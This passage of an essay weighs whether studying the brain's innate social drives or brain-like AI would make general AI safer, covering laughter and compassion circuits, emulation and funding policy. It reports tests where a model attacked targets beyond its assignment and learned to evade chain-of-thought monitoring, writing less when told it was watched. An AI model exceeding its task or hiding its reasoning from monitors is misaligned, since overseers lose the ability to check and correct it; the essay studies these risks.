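- **and** they have evidence that other people or animals are involved,
- **then** they trigger laughter and make the animal feel safer and more energetic.

A baby being tickled by her father meets all of these conditions through touch, sound and sight, with no need for concepts. When an adult laughs at a story about a disastrous job interview, nothing is touching him and nothing in the room looks dangerous, so he doesn't meet any of the conditions that directly.

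The thought assessor fills the gap. In its simplest form, it computes a prediction p = Σwᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ is the activity of one cortical neuron and wᵢ is the strength of that neuron's connection to the assessor. If s is 1 when the laughter circuit fires and 0 when it doesn't, each connection changes by Δwᵢ = η(s − p)xᵢ, where η sets the speed of learning. Suppose one of the baby's neurons responds to the silly voice her father uses before tickling her. It is active when s is 1 and p is still near 0, so its connection strengthens. A neuron that responds to the carpet is also active during tickling, but it is active for hours when nobody laughs too, so its connection ends up weak.

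In Byrnes's account, the prediction can eventually set off the reaction by itself. The child then laughs at the voice before anyone touches her, and twenty years later she laughs at stories in which the danger is purely social. The innate rule stays the same, but the situations that trigger it become much more abstract. Marblestone thinks the laughter response would in turn teach the learning subsystem which of its own patterns to treat as playful or friendly.

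A computer model from 2012 shows that this kind of bootstrapping can work from very crude innate cues. Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman gave a program a simple built-in detector for events in which one moving thing makes another move. The thing causing the movement was usually a hand, so the program used these events as labels and learned to recognise hands. It also had a built-in face detector, and it used the assumption that people look towards their hands to learn to detect the direction of someone's gaze. This doesn't show that infants or their reward circuits do it the same way.

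### The evidence for a steering subsystem

In 2023 Jonah Langlieb, Fei Chen, Evan Macosko and colleagues published an atlas of the mouse brain that sorted cells by which genes they use. They found the greatest variety of neurons in deep regions such as the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Some neuroscientists had expected the cortex to contain the most types, and one had estimated a thousand there. Different parts of the cortex mostly contain the same types in different proportions.

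Chen and Macosko explain the pattern with a version of Byrnes's division. They describe the number of cell types in a region as growing roughly as N^α, where N is its number of neurons. In the learning subsystem α is well below 1, so extra neurons mostly belong to existing types, much as an artificial network can be enlarged without changing its design. In the steering subsystem they put α above 1, so doubling the neurons more than doubles the types. They argue that this is because every innate behaviour needs its own machinery. Swallowing, for instance, takes dozens of muscles in a precise order, timed around breathing to keep food out of the airway.

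Swallowing also shows that the atlas reveals little about compassion, because a region might need hundreds of cell types to keep an animal breathing and fed without computing any subtle reward. A count of cell types doesn't rule out innate knowledge in the cortex either, since the genome could wire the same types differently in different places, as critics such as Pinker might argue. Chen and Macosko's paper has not been peer reviewed, and they thank Byrnes for inspiring the concept and for help during the writing. Their proposal is therefore an elaboration of his theory by two people who know the cell data very well, rather than a separate confirmation of it.

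Human patients provide more direct evidence about emotions. Chen and Macosko cite cases in which electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus made patients feel despair, shame or extreme generosity. In the despair case, from 1999, a woman being treated for Parkinson's disease became deeply sad soon after the current was switched on and recovered within about 90 seconds of it being switched off. Such cases are strong evidence that the deep brain handles more than hunger and reflexes. But current spreads to passing nerve fibres, and triggering shame with an electrode doesn't show what normally triggers it, which a programmer would need to know.

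Experiments on mice come closer to that. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has identified neurons in the hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant, drive the mouse to look for company and increase its interactions when it finds some. Loneliness therefore looks much like hunger, with a need that builds up and a behaviour that satisfies it. At Caltech, David Anderson's laboratory found a different set of hypothalamic neurons that combine the animal's sexual drive with social contact to control mating. Byrnes would predict separate cells for separate social drives. However, a mouse that wants company need not care how its companion feels, and nearly every theory of the brain would predict that mating is controlled somewhere near the hypothalamus.

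Young songbirds offer the best evidence that reward can depend on something the animal has learned. Their dopamine signals track a remembered song, which no gene could specify in detail. Byrnes's theory accounts for this with something like a thought assessor for "sounds like my tutor". Nobody has shown that the bird's brain contains one in the form he describes, and the bird might instead compare its singing with the remembered song in circuits specific to song. Fruit flies have roughly 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which shows that even a small brain can use many separate teaching signals at once. This supports the general design, but a fly has far fewer signals than the hundreds or thousands that Byrnes expects in a mammal.

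The evidence on laughter is mixed. Marblestone writes that researchers have found the relevant circuits in tickled rats. According to ABC News' *Tickled Rats and Stand-up Comics* (2012), the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp found that rats will stimulate their own brains at every site that produces the chirps they make when tickled, so the chirping circuits are rewarding. In 2023 Michael Brecht's group in Berlin reported that part of the midbrain responds to tickling and play, and that shutting it down reduced play and ticklishness. But in *A Theory of Laughter*, Byrnes suspects that nobody has studied the neurons that carry out his rule, though he thinks a laboratory could soon find them by standard methods.

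In people, the cortex seems to be heavily involved in laughter. BrainFacts' *No Laughing (Gray) Matter* reports that patients whose epileptic seizures take the form of laughter often have damage in the hypothalamus, but also in the frontal or temporal poles of the cortex. Bownds (2026) quotes the abstract of a review based on stimulation and recordings inside human brains, which traces spontaneous laughter to a network in the cingulate and temporal regions. Byrnes could reply that thought assessors take their input from the cortex, so stimulating the right part of it should make someone laugh. That is a fair answer, but it means these observations can't distinguish his theory from one in which the cortex alone controls laughter.

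### Sympathy and approval

Compassion is harder to explain than laughter, because an innate circuit has to respond to what somebody else is feeling. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) suggests a mechanism. When you meet someone's eye, innate detectors for faces and voices trigger a signal that roughly means "I am thinking of a person". For a fraction of a second, this signal turns your attention away from your own bodily sensations. Any feeling the cortex represents at that moment is probably your guess about the other person's feeling, and the steering subsystem can treat it as such.

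The resulting reward is roughly R = f × a × v, where v is how good or bad the other person seems to feel, a is how strongly their presence arouses you, and f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. A friend's pain makes R negative, so you feel bad, while an enemy's pain makes R positive. *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) divides the rewards from this circuit into four streams, according to whether the other person is thinking about you at the time.

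| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend or idol** | Sympathy reward: you want them to be happy | Approval reward: you want them to think well of you |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation reward: you want to pick a fight |

Sympathy reward makes people want to relieve suffering, but it also gives them a reason to look away from it, because ignoring a suffering friend ends the unpleasant feeling at least as quickly as helping does. People can get the same relief by deciding that the sufferer is an enemy or isn't quite a person. Byrnes thinks this explains some dehumanisation.

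Byrnes attributes much of the rest of social life to approval reward. According to *Social drives 2* (Byrnes, 2025), it leads people to seek credit, avoid blame and follow the norms of those they admire, which is why thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds rather than forty-year-olds. Imagining an admirer's reaction brings a faint version of the reward. Byrnes guesses that a typical person may do this 10,000 times a day and that it feels like pride. Approval reward also restrains sympathy. Sympathy alone would favour slipping an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink, but most people don't, partly because others would be appalled. A programmer who copied sympathy but not approval reward would therefore reproduce only part of what makes people decent.

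Readers have objected to the switch between friend and enemy. Commenting on *Social drives 1*, one pointed out that people can feel real compassion for an injured enemy soldier while still opposing him, and can admire a rival they dislike. Another doubted that approval could explain why people punish those who break norms, since punishment wins approval only where others already see it as a sign of good values. Byrnes answered that people first get angry for ordinary reasons, as when one sister wants pizza and the other's preference for sushi gets in the way. In his account, everyone then learns that anger at something signals a commitment to its opposite, and people start punishing others to send that signal. The reader found this plausible but still wanted an explanation of how the brain updates the switch.

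Byrnes says that, as far as he knows, science has not yet identified the friend and enemy neurons. He is confident about thought assessors but says his ideas about the specific instincts are speculative, and he keeps revising them. In June 2026, for example, he added a note to his earlier essay on liking and admiring that advises readers not to bother with it. A funder would be paying to test a promising guess, and the first useful result might be evidence that the circuit doesn't exist.

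### Whether drives can be studied apart from learning

The plan assumes that scientists can understand compassion without also learning how the cortex works. The two are harder to separate in Byrnes's own theory, because thought assessors are part of the learning subsystem, and his account of compassion depends on attention and on a learning rate that changes from moment to moment. Fully understanding compassion would therefore teach scientists quite a lot about how the brain trains itself.

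Most of what they learned would probably already be familiar to engineers. Since 1960, engineers have used the rule given above for updating a thought assessor. That rule depends little on the details of the cortex's general algorithm, the knowledge Byrnes most wants to delay. The main risk of spillover comes from training signals such as an infant's interest in faces and voices, which may make learning efficient. But those attention drives are in category A, and funders could postpone research on them.

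The AI researcher Beren Millidge raises a more basic challenge, arguing that empathy did not have to evolve separately. In his account, an animal learns to predict its own rewards, and these predictions extend to other animals because another animal in pain resembles itself in pain. If he is right, there may be no separate compassion circuit to find, and understanding empathy would require studying learning.

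In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes replies that brains easily attach different feelings to similar things, as when someone loves feta and dislikes tofu. If your friend stubs a toe and you feel no pain, your brain should soon learn that this differs from stubbing your own. His theory implies that empathetic feelings of this kind fade unless an innate signal keeps renewing them.

USC Dornsife reports an experiment in which people came to care more about someone whose happiness the researchers had linked to a reward for the participant, and the effect remained after the rewards stopped. This suggests that learning can create some concern for others that lasts at least briefly without rewards. The experiment is weak evidence for Millidge's stronger claim, because the participants already had social instincts that could have sustained the new attachment.

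### From mice to people

Most of the detailed work is on mice, which recognise one another largely by smell. Byrnes worries that the innate drives behind human social life may differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees. In a 2023 atlas of the human brain, Kimberly Siletti and colleagues also found great variety among neurons outside the cortex, so the broad pattern seems to hold in humans as well as mice, though the particular circuits may differ.

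Research on voles shows the appeal and the danger of comparing species. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, but montane voles don't. In 1992 Thomas Insel and Lawrence Shapiro found that the two species have receptors for the hormone oxytocin in different parts of the brain, and many researchers came to see the receptor as essential to pair bonding. In 2023 Devanand Manoli, Nirao Shah and colleagues bred prairie voles without the receptor, and the animals still formed pairs. Since thirty years of work on one receptor in one rodent could mislead researchers this much, we shouldn't expect to infer how human compassion works directly from mice.

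Marblestone nevertheless recommends comparing the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts. The aim is to learn how brains teach themselves, which is more realistic than copying one exactly. An engineer may not need the human values of f, a and v if the general method of computing them works. But researchers would still need to test a method taken from mice against human behaviour before anyone could call the result compassion.

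### What people would do with the knowledge

The research plan would not by itself lead developers to use its findings. A company that wants its system to finish tasks may see sympathy as a drawback, since a sympathetic machine might refuse profitable work. A reward for a measurable result is also easier to write and check than a reward for sympathy.

There are some reasons to expect interest in this research. Geoffrey Hinton has said he is becoming more optimistic because mammals have a maternal instinct, which lets a baby control a much more capable adult, and Marblestone thinks research on steering circuits could turn this idea into an actual programme. Chen and Macosko point out that developers already add a crude reward function after a language model's main training, by fitting another model to people's ratings of the language model's answers. They suggest that biological brains have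 far richer reward functions, with many opposing drives. A developer who agreed would have a commercial reason to want better reward functions. Marblestone concedes, though, that Byrnes's account of the brain has little relevance to AI safety if today's language models lead all the way to general intelligence. It is also unclear whether a machine with brain-like drives would be safe.

The knowledge could also help people manipulate one another. Byrnes notes that anyone who cares about your wellbeing can be pressured by the emotions you show, including fake ones. A company that knew exactly which cues make a brain register "a person who admires me" could build a chatbot to supply them all day. Firms already do much of this by trial and error. Chen and Macosko list processed sugar and social media among the products that exploit old drives, and their makers designed them without a map of the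 hypothalamus. New drugs or implants that act on the drives directly would be more worrying. If friend and enemy cells exist, an army might pay for a way to silence the friend cells in its soldiers. That would presumably take years of medical development and be much harder to hide than a chatbot, so regulators would have a chance to intervene.

### Which half is harder to decode

Byrnes believes the cortex is easier to understand than the hypothalamus and brainstem. Its structure is similar throughout, so someone who understood one patch might understand most of it. The hypothalamus and brainstem lack this uniformity, and he allows that the circuits behind altruism may be "a frightfully complicated mess". Chen and Macosko agree that researchers can't rely on shared principles in these regions and will have to describe thousands of cell types one by one, many of them so rare that they are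 hard even to count. Byrnes adds that nearly all the researchers with a talent for algorithms work on the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, so he is asking the smaller group to solve the harder problem first.

He has two partial answers. First, safety researchers need only the social circuits, and he expects each to be a fairly simple function from inputs to outputs once someone finds it. Second, cheaper wiring maps would help most in these regions.

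In the two-route model, suppose scientists reach a usable understanding of human social drives at a constant rate of d per year, and somebody finds the learning algorithm, by either route, at a constant rate of a per year. The chance that the drives come first is then d/(d + a). The table uses invented rates, keeping the earlier 0.02 for neuroscience and 0.06 for machine learning, which make a 0.08, and assuming that d is 0.02.

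| Policy | d | a | Chance that drives come first | Average wait for the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.02 | 0.08 | 20% | 12.5 years |
| Halve neuroscience research on learning | 0.02 | 0.07 | 22% | 14.3 years |
| Double research on social drives | 0.04 | 0.08 | 33% | 12.5 years |
| Double it, with some spillover into AI | 0.04 | 0.09 | 31% | 11.1 years |

Doubling research on drives does far more than halving research on learning to raise the chance that drives are understood before the algorithm is found. The advantage is smaller if neuroscience is more likely than other research to find the algorithm. With those two rates swapped, doubling research on drives raises the chance to 33%, while halving research on learning raises it to 29%. Spillover from research on drives would cancel the gain only if it doubled the rate at which people find the algorithm. But even a little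 spillover would bring the algorithm forward, which supporters of delay would count as a loss.

The model may overstate the plan's benefit, since doubling the money may not double the rate of progress on a problem this hard. If Byrnes is right about the difficulty and d is only 0.005, doubling it raises the chance from about 6% to 11%, so the drives would most likely still come second. Research on them would have medical uses in any case. Most drugs for psychiatric illness act on chemical signals that come from the steering subsystem, and Chen and Macosko cite the success of GLP-1 drugs, best known for treating obesity, against addiction. Health funders therefore have a reason to pay for this research whether or not they accept the argument about AI.

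## Whether brain-like AI would be a safer route

Supporters of delay think an early discovery of the brain's learning algorithm would be bad. They are wrong if brain-like general AI would be safer than general AI built from large language models. In that case, funders should pay for more research on how brains learn so that the safer kind arrives first.

| | Built from large language models | Brain-like AI |
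|---|---|---|
| Where goals come from | Imitating human text, then training with rewards | A reward function, acting throughout learning |
| Whether people can read its reasoning | Partly, because the model writes much of it down | Probably not, unless somebody designs it to write |
| How suddenly ability could rise | Mostly step by step, with tests of each model | Perhaps within two years, on Byrnes's guess |
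| How many could build it | A few companies with large data centres | Perhaps tens of thousands of groups |

### What the brain has that AI lacks

People are the only general intelligence anyone has observed, and they often care about one another. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), by Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues including Zador and Marblestone, proposes a research programme based on that observation. It divides AI safety into three parts, using a framework DeepMind published in 2018. Robustness means behaving sensibly when the input is unfamiliar or someone has tampered with it. Specification means doing what people mean even when their words are ambiguous. Assurance means that people can check whether the system is working as intended.

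The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, written by one of the fifteen, illustrates robustness with a photograph of the author's dog. An image classifier correctly labels the dog a chihuahua. After someone adds carefully chosen noise, too faint for a person to notice, the classifier confidently labels it a microwave. Larger datasets and more computing power have not fixed this weakness, and language models have a similar one. People are much harder to fool, but in 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues found that some altered images also misled people who saw them for less than a tenth of a second.

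For robustness, Mineault and colleagues propose building accurate computer models of animals' sensory systems, working out what makes those systems hard to fool, and putting that into AI. They have three proposals for specification. Developers could train existing AI further on recordings of brain activity, so that it represents the world more as people do. Scientists could infer the brain's reward functions from behaviour and neural data. Or developers could retrace the sequence of problems our ancestors faced as they evolved, in the hope that the same guardrails emerge. For assurance, Mineault and colleagues would use neuroscientists' methods to examine the inside of artificial networks. The most ambitious proposals involve simulating minds by training a model on an animal's brain activity and giving it a virtual body, by modelling neurons in biophysical detail, or by scaling up cognitive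 scientists' models of reasoning.

Most of this work could improve the AI that companies already sell, for example by giving language models better defences against tampering. The paper is therefore a good argument for studying the brain but a weak one for hurrying towards brain-like general AI. One stated benefit of training AI on brain data is few-shot learning, the ability to pick up a task from a handful of examples, which is close to what supporters of delay want to postpone. The paper favours methods that improve safety without drastically increasing capability, but training on brain data could increase both.

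They acknowledge that people wage war, favour their own group and fall for manipulation, and that a naive copy would do the same. Copying one admirable person, such as Gandhi, raises hard questions about identity and values. Identical twins can lead very different lives, so a copy with different experiences might not stay admirable. The authors therefore want to copy selected properties, such as robust perception and the ability to cooperate. They also concede that many of the proposals exist only as white papers, blog posts and short talks, and that some ways of replicating neural systems could increase risk. The Transmitter essay adds that scientists don't yet know why people resist doctored images, how they balance competing rewards, or how they simulate other minds well enough to cooperate.

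### Where the goals would come from

A language model is first trained to imitate a huge amount of human writing. This teaches it grammar and also what people tend to want, refuse and apologise for, without anyone having to define good behaviour in a formula. The results can be bad. In February 2023, an early version of Microsoft's Bing assistant told a journalist that it wanted to hack computers and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. But developers can correct much of this with further training, because the model already has the relevant concepts and can usually follow instructions in plain English.

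Byrnes expects brain-like AI to start without that advantage. He thinks it would be a reinforcement learner that makes plans and prefers those it predicts will bring reward. People would matter to it only as far as the reward function made them matter. It could learn from books exactly what people want and still use that knowledge only to get its reward, much as the machine rewarded for its bank balance would eventually hack the bank. Byrnes says nobody knows how to write a reward function that avoids this kind of result.

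The example of humans doesn't show that brain-like AI would be safe, because human kindness seems to rest partly on innate drives that nobody can yet write as code. A brain-like AI might well be safer than a language model if it had those drives, but it would probably be more dangerous without them. The version without them would also be easier to build. The Future of Life Institute's *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous* (2025), an interview with Byrnes, distinguishes "controlled" AI from "social-instinct" AI. Developers of controlled AI try to make the system want what they intend. Developers of social-instinct AI give it something like human social drives and accept that it will make up its own mind, as a grown child does. Neither kind is available yet, because controlled AI needs a reliable way to instil particular goals and social-instinct AI needs code for the social drives.

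Language models are losing some of their advantage because developers now train them heavily with rewards for finishing tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulated computer networks to see if it would attack targets outside its assignment. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, the model completed a simulated attack on a software supplier in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In many cases, its reasoning showed that it had recognised the limits of the task before exceeding them.

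That is roughly how Byrnes expects a reward-driven planner to behave. But the attacks became much rarer when the testers stated explicitly that anything not listed was off limits. Someone building a learner from scratch would first have to make it care about such an instruction.

### Whether people can read the reasoning

Modern language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering a hard question. A person or a second AI can read these steps and look for plans to cheat or cause harm. This works only if the steps reflect what the model is doing and the model can't easily disguise its reasoning.

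In March 2026 the evidence was encouraging. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a study in which researchers told more than 13 models to alter their chains of thought, for example by avoiding a particular word. Most managed it less than 10% of the time. GPT-5.2, told not to write "XOR", wrote it, noted the mistake, then used it four more times. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking controlled only 0.3% of its 10,000-character chains of thought.

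Six months later OpenAI reported a very different result. On more than 13,000 tasks, with reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (word fragments), GPT-5.5 Thinking altered its reasoning as instructed in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. Astra also tended to write less when testers told it that it was being monitored, and in some successful simulated attacks it wrote no reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI describing a "substantial decrease" from earlier models.

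OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* stresses that most of the evidence comes from tests in which the company told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text, and it judged Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra produced about half as many of the more serious warnings of misalignment. This may mean that Astra behaved better, but if the warnings depend on reading the chain of thought, a less readable model would also produce fewer of them.

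Astra's design may be part of the explanation. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes it as a looped transformer, which passes its calculations through the same layers several times before writing the next word. More of the thinking can then happen in numbers that nobody can read. The safety experts Fortune quotes were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning. Brains also loop, a feature dropped in ordinary transformers, so in this respect language models are becoming harder to read as they become more like brains.

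The trend had not reversed by November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the next version was even better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI's researchers attributed the decline to models' growing ability, their architecture, training methods and the wish to save computation. The researchers had found earlier that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model that writes little, though it costs more to run. Companies could therefore keep some of their models' reasoning readable by paying the higher running cost, and regulators could ask them to.

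A brain-like AI's reasoning would probably be harder to read than a language model's. The AI would store what it learned as a huge web of unlabeled concepts that it had formed itself, and it would have no reason to think in English. Engineers could record every number in the system, which no neuroscientist can do with a living person. If the design included Byrnes's thought assessors, engineers could also see which innate signals each idea was predicted to trigger. But a reading of "this plan feels rewarding" is much less informative than a paragraph describing the plan. Language models still have the advantage, though it is smaller than it was at the start of 2026.

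### Speed and the number of builders

Developers of language models release new versions every few months, and outsiders can test each one before the next arrives. Most abilities have grown in steps that people could measure, although testing doesn't catch everything and a particular property can change quickly, as control over written reasoning did in the three models OpenAI compared. If brain-like AI improved as abruptly as Byrnes expects, there would be few intermediate versions to learn from.

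The number of builders could matter more than the safety of each system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five companies each build general AI from language models, and each has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5%. Now suppose that brain-like AI carries a hundredth of that risk per builder, 0.01%, but is cheap enough for 10,000 groups to build. The chance is then 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%.

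The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that no early builder stops later ones or protects against them. If the first builders had safe and very capable systems, they might do both. Even so, anyone who wants to speed up brain-like AI for safety has to show that it would be safe in careless hands or that it would stay expensive. It is unlikely to stay expensive if the brain's efficiency can be copied, since a few dozen chips may be enough to perform a lifetime of brain computation.

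### Why many people would prefer emulation

Whole brain emulation avoids the problem of writing a reward function. If a computer simulates a particular person's brain accurately, the emulation should start with that person's values, including whatever makes them kind. Bostrom's 2014 book weighs three possible advantages of this route: people would understand an emulation's abilities better than those of synthetic AI, an emulation would inherit human motives, and it might become powerful more slowly.

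In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon argued that emulations would not be a stable stopping point, because more capable AI would follow, but that they might help to build that AI safely. Bostrom saw a drawback in this route, which is that the world would have to survive the arrival of emulations and then a second transition to synthetic AI.

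80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation* adds that researchers would probably emulate simpler animals first, which is a reason for optimism because it would give society some warning. It also repeats the worry in Bostrom's book that people could use the technology to build less safe kinds of AI before anyone completed an emulation. How serious this risk is depends on which parts of an emulation are hardest.

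*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) divides emulation into scanning a brain and discovering the rules by which its neurons work. Scanning mostly requires money and machines. A scan would have to capture about 170 trillion synapses, which would take roughly 190,000 machine-years and cost about $100 billion with electron microscopes. A newer method swells the tissue so that its details are visible under ordinary optical microscopes. With faster optics, this method might take 16,000 machine-years and cost about $4 billion.

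Some of the rules for how a brain changes over time are well known. For decades, physiologists have tested the equations for how a neuron responds over milliseconds. Changes over hours and days are harder to study, because synapses change strength, form and disappear. The best imaging methods destroy the tissue, so nobody can watch one synapse in fine detail from day to day. The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring diagram for nearly forty years. The best simulation of it can move like a worm but can't learn. A human emulation without the rules for change might act plausibly for seconds or minutes. With slightly wrong rules, it might drift away from the original person, much as long-term drug use can alter someone's moods and memory.

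Supporters of delay largely mean these missing rules for change when they talk about the brain's learning algorithm. An emulation would need the rules to work on a hard problem for a week, so a successful emulation project would probably have to find the algorithm, or at least a description of it detailed enough for others to use.

Emulation would be much easier to control than brain-like AI because regulators could find the data centres it needs. The same 2026 analysis estimates that running one human emulation at normal speed would take 10,000 to 40,000 H100-class chips, mainly to hold several petabytes of synapse data in memory. At 20,000 chips each, 1% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 would run about 20 emulations. But the analysis expects emulation to arrive well after general AI, and to be at least a year away even if superintelligent AI helped. It also calls the safety case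 "weak", partly because emulations would not obviously be more trustworthy than AI.

Fewer than 500 people worldwide work on brain emulation, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. Max Schons, who started that report with Isaak Freeman, says in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that he took up the subject mainly to reduce the risks of AI. Because AI has moved so fast, he is now less certain that emulation would help, but he thinks readers may well see the first human emulation within a few decades.

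### Partial emulations

In *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* (2026), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI safety researcher who posts on the forum LessWrong as TsviBT, builds on Bostrom's warning to argue against the whole field. He agrees that a true emulation would be a great help, since the emulated person could increase their own intelligence and then protect humanity from unsafe AI. But he objects to the research needed to get there, because he thinks it would be good to solve nearly all of the problems involved but bad to solve anywhere between 5% and 95% of them.

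He starts from the premise that researchers will probably learn to emulate some parts of the brain long before others. A partial emulation could be a simulation of one neuron that stays accurate for a long time, or of a patch of cortex, and need not resemble a person. If the finished emulation would be powerful, some of its parts must be powerful too, and AI developers could use them without waiting for the rest.

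Developers would use machine learning to fill the gaps in their knowledge of the brain. Finding an algorithm that works is much easier than finding the one humans use, so the system would gain ability faster than it gained human values. Benson-Tilsen imagines a system that behaves like a person for 30 seconds and then slowly becomes stranger as its substitute learning rules take over. An emulation project might run into the same problem, since training on behaviour is an obvious way to make up for missing brain data.

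Benson-Tilsen thinks testing on animals wouldn't remove the danger. One commenter expected a mouse emulation to be harmless however long it ran, and thought that even a greatly sped-up chimpanzee would be friendlier towards people than a scaled-up language model. Benson-Tilsen answered that someone else could take the emulated mouse cortex, enlarge it and train it for other purposes. He also doubts that a secret project could finish the work alone, because staff leave and knowing that something can be done helps competitors.

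He lists several ways in which he could be wrong:

- Some combinations of beliefs about the wider strategic situation would justify a crash programme even if the rest of his argument held.
- An emulation of the brain's electrical activity alone, with no ability to learn, might be fairly easy to build and useful.
- Some research, especially connectomics that doesn't try to extract the learning algorithm, might do more good than harm, which he believes "a little bit".
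- Flourish, or the similarly funded Astera Neuro, might find the dangerous algorithms first, in which case an emulation project would have little left to give away.
- AI developers might find partial emulations much harder to exploit than he expects.

He adds that he is not an expert in neuroscience and formed these opinions recently. The third exception matters because mapping is the part of emulation research with the clearest uses elsewhere.

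In the comments, Byrnes agreed about projects that aim to emulate a human, but he again defended brain mapping, which he expects to add little to what is known about the cortex and much to what is known about the innate parts of the brain. He says those parts contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, of which laboratories carefully characterise about ten a year. At that rate, characterising 3,000 groups would take 300 years, and a map could show which ones to study first.

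Benson-Tilsen and Byrnes differ mainly on how much delay they would give up for progress on safety. Benson-Tilsen would oppose nearly anything that noticeably brings general AI closer, and he suspects that research safe enough to publish will avoid the hard questions about how minds come to have stable values. Byrnes replies that nobody can postpone general AI forever, and that a small risk of speeding it up is worth taking for a good chance of learning how to make it kind. Another commenter thought Benson-Tilsen had rated emulation too highly, because a few people with enhanced digital minds would hold enormous power, and history gives little reason to trust such people.

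Any one emulation project may have little effect on AI timelines. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that $100 million spent on emulation research would bring general AI forward by about a day on average. But that average could still include the case that worries Benson-Tilsen, since a 1-in-3,650 chance of bringing it forward by ten years also averages one day.

### If language models get there first

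All of these arguments depend partly on doubt that language models will reach general ability. Byrnes calls the models "virtuosos at applying already-existing knowledge" and thinks they lack the human ability to work out something new. If he is wrong, brain-like AI may arrive too late to be either the main threat or the safer alternative.

The same doubt applies to emulation. One commenter told Benson-Tilsen that leaks from emulation research hardly matter, because AI companies are already improving their systems without trouble. He replied that relying on an emulation for rescue assumes that human brains have some decisive ability that AI lacks. If they do, researchers could leak it while working toward an emulation. If they don't, an emulation would have no special advantage, and a partial one would give developers little that they don't already have. Emulation may have good prospects only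 if other AI development halts worldwide for a long time, and the 2026 analysis finds most of emulation's value in that scenario.

The results of 2026 make the doubt harder to sustain. OpenAI classified GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model it had released to reach its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, and companies report that AI does a growing share of their research. Mowshowitz also mentions a claimed computer-checkable proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with Claude, though he had not yet examined it. If the proof is correct, it would be hard to describe as applying existing knowledge.

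A machine can check the answers to most of these tasks, such as code and proofs. Language models still learn from vastly more text than a child hears, and the agents that tried open-ended research failed to satisfy the original authors. The doubt is still reasonable, but it is a poor basis for a policy that fails if language models keep improving.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that general AI built from language models has a 10% chance of ending in disaster and that brain-like AI has a 20% chance of arriving first. If brain-like AI is half as dangerous, at 5%, the overall risk is 9%, and a research programme that doubled its chance of arriving first would lower the risk to 8%. If brain-like AI is twice as dangerous, at 20%, the overall risk is 12%, and the programme would raise it to 14%. If the two cases are equally likely, the programme adds half a percentage point of risk on average,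 before counting the harm of general AI arriving sooner. As long as nobody can write the reward function, the more dangerous case looks more likely, so funders have little reason to speed up brain-like AI for the sake of safety.

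## What happened when governments restricted research funding

A government that wanted to slow research on learning algorithms would probably start by refusing to fund it, which is quicker than passing a criminal law and avoids most arguments about free speech. The United States has restricted funding for human embryonic stem cell research, experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and research on firearm injuries, with very different results.

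### How a restriction acts on a field

If a government stops funding a share s of a field's work and other funders replace a fraction r of the money, the field loses s(1 − r) of its work. For example, if the government paid for 60% of the work, the field loses 60% if nobody replaces the money and 30% if others replace half of it. At first r is usually close to zero, because donors need time to raise money and universities need time to set up laboratories that the government doesn't pay for. It may rise a great deal later.

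New grants normally stop first, while existing ones run to the end of their term unless the agency suspends them. Senior scientists with several grants move their staff to permitted projects. Doctoral students and junior researchers, who have only a few years to build a reputation, choose a different subject. Scientists who stay in the field spend more time raising money and showing auditors that they haven't misused public funds.

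When a restriction ends, money can return within a year, but people take longer. Students who went into another field rarely come back, and training a replacement takes five years or more. Even an accidental interruption can delay funding long after it ends. Duane Morris' *Recap* (2026) describes what followed when the NIH's legal authority to fund small businesses lapsed in October 2025. Companies could not apply for about nine months. Congress renewed the programmes in April 2026, but the backlog has pushed awards well into 2027.

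### Human embryonic stem cells, 2001 to 2009

Embryonic stem cells can turn into any of the body's more than 200 cell types. James Thomson's team at the University of Wisconsin first isolated human ones in 1998. To start a new cell line, a population of cells that keeps dividing in the laboratory, scientists had to destroy an embryo a few days old. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal money could pay for research only on lines that already existed. Scientists could still create and study new lines with private or state money. Before 2001 the NIH had invited grant applications in this field but had not awarded any, so American scientists lost only funding they had expected to receive.

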